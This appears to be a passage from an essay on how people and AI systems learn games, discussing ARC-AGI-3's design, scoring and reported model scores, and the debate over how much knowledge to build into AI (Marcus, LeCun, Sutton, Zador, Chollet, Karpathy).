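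Most people learned to look further ahead. In Four in a Row, all 12 players came to choose the best move more often, as judged by a program that can evaluate every option. In Othello, 10 of 11 made better choices in critical positions, and in CircleCat all nine became better at cutting off the cat's escape routes. Some of the improvement appeared within the first ten games.

The researchers then tested four AI agents built on language models and designed to improve by storing lessons from earlier games. Over 128 games each, their gains were erratic and often disappeared. Some agents wrote down sensible principles, such as keeping one's options open, but didn't apply them. In Four in a Row, they sometimes described a threat correctly but misjudged where a piece would land.

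The study has few players per game and only four agent designs, so it shows a weakness in current ways of storing lessons rather than a fixed limit of pretrained models. In *Reason to Play*, a model could look back over its whole record of a game, which is easier than turning past games into a few useful lessons. Still, a model that has read a lot about strategy can talk about it well long before it plays well, like a person who has read chess books without playing.

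### A test that should need only core knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, tried to design games that are not familiar from human writing, as Othello and games about keys and doors are. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 such games, 110 of them private. Each takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells that changes only when the player acts. Players have a few keys, sometimes a click, and no instructions, so they have to work out the goal as well as the rules.

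The designers allowed only core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, or that some things pursue goals. They excluded numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), all people share core knowledge and typically acquire it before age four. The test thus depends on everyone having this knowledge, whether or not it is innate.

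Scoring follows Chollet's view that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each level, the score is

(human number of actions / program's number of actions)²

with a cap just above human efficiency. If people need 10 actions and the program needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100 it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15, so a program that wins only the first three levels at human efficiency scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

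The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. The human action count is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes those who gave up.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored close to zero, far below the 6.7% a program would have scored by winning only the first level of every five-level game as efficiently as a human. Scores then rose very quickly.

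| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave the 70.3% and 79% figures in two posts in November 2026.

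The setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup, made for OpenAI's models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. This software accounts for the last 37 points of the 99.9% score, but by ARC Prize's description it contains no advice about the games, and the 62.7% score on the standard setup was already far above anything in March. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore only partly right to credit the software for the 99.9%.

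Some other setups do contain advice. In the spring, the foundation had researchers build software around three of the public games and then tested it on the rest. With one such system, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Human designers had put their own knowledge of the games into the software, and that knowledge helped only where it fitted, as with AXIOM's distances. The same caution applies to Tufa Labs' winning score of 72.56% in the foundation's 2026 contest (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), because contestants build their systems for this test.

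### How much of the score comes from human data

The March results show that knowledge learned from human data does not by itself produce a high score. The March models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text, including plenty about games, and could hardly finish a level. But the later models may have had better training in reasoning, more relevant data or both, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

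Training a model on similar puzzles is the most direct way to raise its score through data. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which use static puzzles rather than games. Those puzzles encode colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used this code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code or named the test. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions, after which the test would no longer be unfamiliar to it.

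For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the 25 public ones, and it tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official list. These measures make it unlikely that Astra got its score by memorising answers. Astra could still have practised on invented games in the same format, which would teach a model useful habits, such as testing every key first or using the first level to learn how the game works. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI's training data are not public.

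Astra's behaviour suggests that it does more than recall. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. EMPA does something similar, but with a vocabulary that people wrote. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this extraordinarily vindicating after years of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that little is known about how Astra works.

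Even a perfect score would not show that a machine can do well with core knowledge alone, because players bring knowledge that the games were designed not to require. An adult tester has played games before, and a language model has been trained on descriptions of thousands. Researchers could test how much this matters by training a model on data without any games and giving it the same test. They could also change the rules in the middle of a game, so that a safe object becomes deadly. Botos and colleagues recommend such games for future studies because none of their games changed rules partway through. A player who relies on familiar patterns should take longer to recover from the change than one who keeps checking the rules against what happens.

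## Arguments about how much to build into AI systems

Developers of an AI system must decide what it should know before it starts to play. They can write knowledge in by hand, choose a design that makes some things easy to learn, pretrain the system on human data, or let it learn from its own experience. People who argue about this choice often cite evidence about human talent, much of which is irrelevant.

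### Which evidence about people is relevant

Heritability is little help in deciding what to build into an AI system. Twin studies and practice surveys examine why some people play better than others, but a developer needs to know what lets a learner play well at all. An expectation that every player shares adds nothing to heritability because it doesn't explain differences between players, but a machine might still need it. And if chess skill were 80% heritable because genes affect how long people can concentrate, a program that never tires would gain nothing from imitating the effect of those genes.

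Experiments on what all players share are more useful. Dubey and colleagues redrew video games and showed how much prior knowledge speeds up learning, but not that anyone should write such knowledge into a program by hand. Newborn chicks search for hidden objects, which suggests that a brain can start out expecting objects to persist, but not that every learner must start that way.

### Marcus, LeCun and the blank slate

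In October 2017 Gary Marcus, a psychologist, debated innateness with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). Marcus later expressed the question as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. For a machine, innate means present before training starts. A true blank slate would have no r or k, and its a would be little more than a rule for adjusting the network after a reward. Programs differ widely in how close they come to this:

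| Program | Innate algorithms (a) | Innate representations (r) | Innate knowledge (k) | Experience (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Reinforcement learning, tree search | Grid for the board, convolutional network | Rules and symmetries of Go | Millions of games against itself |
| DQN | Reinforcement learning | Screen pixels, convolutional network | Nothing about any game | Long practice at each Atari game |
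| EMPA | Bayesian inference, planned exploration | Vocabulary for describing games | The kinds of movement and contact a game can have | Roughly as much play as a person needs |
| Language model | Learning to predict text, usually followed by reinforcement learning | Text cut into short pieces | Almost nothing written by hand | Enormous amounts of human text |

Marcus argues that AlphaGo Zero's success shows the value of built-in structure, because DQN had much less of it and nobody had shown that DQN could play Go well. He suspected, but did not show, that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go, failed and not reported it. AlphaGo Zero's built-in tree search clearly mattered, since the program played far worse without it.

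The more specific parts, such as the symmetries and most of the rules, proved easier to remove. Marcus had expected a system for both Atari and board games to need more innate machinery than a program for either alone. In 2019 MuZero played both with less built-in knowledge of the games than AlphaZero had, although it kept the search and added a component for learning how a game works. In terms of the formula, DeepMind removed most of the innate knowledge (k) and kept the algorithms (a).

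For the debate, Marcus listed ten things that AI systems might need innately, based on his own earlier work and Spelke's. They include representations of objects, places, paths and individuals that last over time, and the distinction between a type and an example of it, such as ladders in general and one particular ladder. The list also includes operations on variables, which let a rule such as "x opens y" apply to any x and y, as well as cause and effect, the uses of objects, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate.

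Marcus found this odd, because LeCun is best known for his work on convolutional networks, which build in one item on the list, the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. LeCun also wrote in 1989 that networks generalise better the more knowledge their designers build in. But someone can accept convolution as a useful shortcut and still think a system could learn everything on the list.

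Later results support LeCun on part of the list. V-JEPA, developed at Meta while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, learned from video to predict that hidden objects persist, but it did not reliably learn about solidity or collisions. Language models now win unfamiliar games, and their knowledge of objects and causes comes mostly from data.

Marcus can reply that GPT-6 Astra plays these games by writing compact symbolic rules, the kind of structure he said AI needs. But a system may need such rules without its programmers having to supply them. If Astra learned to write rules during training, Marcus was right that the ability matters, and LeCun was right that it need not be innate.

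It may still be worth building in an ability that a system could learn. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which could die if it had to learn its footing by falling. A robot that can walk when it leaves the factory would also avoid learning by falling. A Go program, however, can lose a million games and use only some electricity. The best amount of built-in knowledge therefore depends on how much harm mistakes do, as well as on what a system could learn in principle. Marcus conceded that nobody had searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem.

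### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of game-playing programs. He describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a breakthrough comes from general methods that use far more computation, above all search and learning.

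Computer chess is one of Sutton's main examples. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into programs, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it improve without anyone adding knowledge.

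The argument holds only if built-in knowledge slows later progress, rather than just becoming less important. Suppose a general program gains 60 rating points each time its computing power doubles. A program with hand-written knowledge starts 300 points ahead but gains only 20 per doubling, because its rules don't benefit from extra computing power. The gap shrinks by 40 points per doubling and disappears after seven and a half doublings, which takes 15 years if computing power doubles every two years. If the hand-written knowledge didn't slow its progress, that program would stay 300 points ahead.

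Convolution seems to be a harmless kind of built-in knowledge. Sutton says that modern vision networks keep it while discarding older hand-designed methods. But he opposes building in ideas about space, objects, agents or symmetries, which make up much of what Marcus and Spelke think infants start with. He wants programs to discover things as people do rather than contain what people have already discovered.

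The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that the successful systems still contained human knowledge, because people had designed the networks, chosen the training methods and labelled the data. He gives the example of a vision network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in way to work out an object's true colour from the camera image. Brooks argues that if researchers fix this by collecting and labelling millions more pictures, they are still putting their knowledge in, only in a different place.

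Brooks also doubted that the approach was affordable, because chips were improving more slowly and large training runs were already too expensive for university departments. He was right that a few rich companies would dominate, but the cost has not stopped them from training much larger models. Sutton's pattern has also held in the family of games that EMPA was designed for. By 2026, the best language models had caught up with EMPA without using its hand-built vocabulary.

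The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had strongly followed Sutton's principles. The finding shows which methods researchers adopted, but not how well the alternatives would have done with the same money and effort.

Language models are an awkward case for both sides. They depend on general learning and huge amounts of computation, as Sutton recommended, but most of what they learn comes from people, which Sutton criticised in 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025), Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, agreed that developers add human bias when they select data, fine-tune models and design rewards. Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience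 (Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

Go is a precedent for Sutton's view, since AlphaGo Zero beat a version of AlphaGo that had started from human games. But most tasks lack Go's clear results and unlimited practice games. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about working at OpenAI on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a mouse and keyboard. Clicking at random almost never completed a task, so the agent received too few rewards to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model.

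Karpathy's story shows that human data can get a learner past the stage where it never succeeds, but not that the data still helps once the learner can succeed by itself. A system that begins with human text could later outgrow it, or habits learned from humans could limit the system, as they may have limited the earlier AlphaGo. Go is the clearest test so far, and no comparable experiment exists for the open-ended tasks that language models do.

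### The size of the genome

Animals seem to offer a way to settle the question, because evolution also determined how much to build into them. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species digs like its biological parents.

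Zador then calculates how this information could reach the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it holds at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

which is a little under one gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To specify where a connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need

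10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 600,000 times as much as the whole genome can hold. A small worm, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list them all. The human genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. A rule can be very short, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", and still wire up any number of neurons.

The calculation shows only that the genome can't list the brain's connections one by one. It doesn't show that the genome contains no knowledge, or that people must learn nearly everything. A compact rule can produce a specific behaviour, as in the burrowing mice, and the rules of chess take up a tiny fraction of a gigabyte. The calculation also doesn't prove that people have innate knowledge of objects, since the genome's capacity could go to other things.

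In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and three colleagues later tested whether compact rules can produce skill. They used a small network as an artificial genome. It took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and returned the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce the large network's connection strengths. For recognising handwritten digits, a small network with 1,973 parameters could generate the 636,010 parameters of the large one, which then got 94% of digits right before any further training. Full training reached about 98%.

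The method also worked for the Atari games BeamRider and Space Invaders. In BeamRider, networks played almost as well as fully trained ones from their first game, even when the artificial genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network it produced. This skill was innate in the sense that each network had it before its first game. But the researchers had developed the genome by training earlier networks on the same game and passing what those networks learned back into it, which natural evolution can't do directly.

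A player of an unfamiliar game needs to learn quickly, and experiments on whether artificial genomes help networks do this had mixed results. On a set of photographs, networks built from such a genome started out better than random ones but then improved at the same rate. A genome developed for handwritten digits even slowed down learning to recognise clothes. But networks for a simulated running animal adapted faster to 50% stronger gravity when they were built from a compressed genome than when they were full copies of a trained network. The copies had picked up odd tricks, such as sliding along on the chin, that didn't work in the stronger gravity. Compressing knowledge can thus remove habits that fit only one situation, but the experiments don't show that it generally makes a network learn better.

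Zador also thought that AI researchers should aim for the abilities of a mouse first, after which human intelligence might be a small step. He expected that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities. Language models have since become good at language and reasoning without first matching a mouse's physical skill. This counts against his forecast, but not against the claim that animals are born with much of what they need.

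### Chollet: skill that developers can buy

Zador's animal examples show that a system may be very skilled without learning quickly. Chollet (2019), whose work led to the ARC tests, bases his definition of intelligence on this distinction between skill and learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any one task by giving it enough prior knowledge or training data. A high score on that task is then weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it already knows.

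Suppose two programs reach the same level at a new board game, one after 200 games and the other after 2 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first learned 10,000 times as efficiently. If programmers had written the best openings into the first program, the comparison would not show that. Chollet therefore wants tests that control, or at least state, what the players know in advance.

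Defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is a good guide to measuring it but doesn't show how to build a system. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program cares whether the diagnoses are right, not whether the program learned efficiently. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is what people ordinarily mean by the word. Efficient learning matters most when a system faces problems that its developers did not foresee.

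Chollet recommended building core knowledge into AI systems. Some researchers also took neural networks' poor results on his puzzles as evidence that the networks lacked the necessary structure. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still made that argument in March 2026, citing Marcus. But by September, according to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models had nearly reached the maximum score on the first ARC test. *PotARCin* instead examines whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule it found in closely related ones. That question is fair, since solving one puzzle doesn't prove that a model fully grasps the rule, but it raises a much narrower doubt than the earlier claim that neural networks lack the necessary structure.

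*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, including Chollet, 2025) describes how prior knowledge helps people learn efficiently. A player's general beliefs about games and the world determine which ideas about the present game seem likely. Someone who has played many platform games might give a 90% chance that touching a moving creature is deadly. EMPA's vocabulary has 14 possible results of contact, and a learner that considered them all equally likely would give death a chance of about 7% and need more evidence to reach the same belief.

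For a developer, that 90% has to be right for the games the system will play, whether it came from genes, earlier games or a book about games.

### Whether pretraining does the work of evolution

Chollet's definition depends on separating priors from experience, and pretraining blurs the two. According to Patel, Meta's language model Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read them all. The model is an extremely slow learner if this text counts as experience, but it may look very efficient if the text is treated as prior knowledge, as it is in ARC-AGI-3, which counts only the actions taken within a game.

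The same question arises for animals. Zador points out that evolution drew on the lives of many quadrillions of individuals, and that training a neural network has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime. On this view, comparing the number of games AlphaGo Zero and Lee Sedol played leaves out what Lee inherited from his ancestors, even though none of them evolved to play Go. Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning, because the word would then cover any change over time, even the formation of rocks. But he and Zador agree that evolution gives each animal a head start.

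Karpathy thinks that pretraining gives machines a similar head start. He told Patel that a zebra can run within minutes of birth because of evolution, not trial and error. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate text from the internet. In an essay reposted by MarketNews, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a way to avoid starting reinforcement learning from nothing.

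Patel objected that evolution passes on a method for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. A comparison of storage capacity partly supports him. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model he mentioned holds about 1.1 trillion bits, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome. A pretrained model can therefore store many facts that no genome could. Zador had similarly suggested that the genome's small size favours general rules, while a copied network also carries over the details.

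Karpathy partly agreed. He said that pretraining gives models both facts and general abilities, such as picking up a new pattern from a few examples in the conversation. He suspected that the facts do harm by making models rely on memory, and he wanted researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge while keeping the abilities. In October 2025 he saw this effect in agents, which did badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. Less than a year later GPT-6 Astra won most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, so stored knowledge evidently need not prevent a model from handling unfamiliar tasks. Astra might still have done better with less of it, but nobody has published a test of that.

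Both sides use the aeroplane as an analogy. Karpathy says that today's models are ghosts rather than animals, and Hua, in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds, meaning that a machine may work well on different principles. Zador had already argued that a plane can't dive into the water to catch a fish, so a machine that has to do everything people do will need a design like theirs. Language models have weakened this argument as it applies to reading, writing and playing games on a screen, but it remains plausible for skills that depend on a body.

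Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a different conclusion from the comparison with evolution in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He accepted that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move from so little data, since their ancestors had done both for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning. If he is right, developers should look for that method instead of adding more knowledge, whether by hand or through pretraining.

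Models have become much better at mathematics and programming since the interview, but that doesn't answer his point about how much data they need to improve. A stronger reply is that new skills can draw on old abilities. Spelke's list of core knowledge includes number and geometry, and a programming student already has language, years of schooling and a teacher. The student's quick progress could come from a better way of learning, from these advantages or from both.

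Chess is too recent for evolution to have shaped anyone's brain for it, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon. The child already understands objects, places, opponents and spoken explanations, so this speed doesn't prove that children have a better way of learning than machines do. Researchers could test whether prior knowledge explains the speed by pretraining a model only on what a child sees and hears before a first chess lesson, then giving the model and the child the same lesson and the same number of practice games. If the model still learned much more slowly, that would support Sutskever's view that the difference lies in how people learn.
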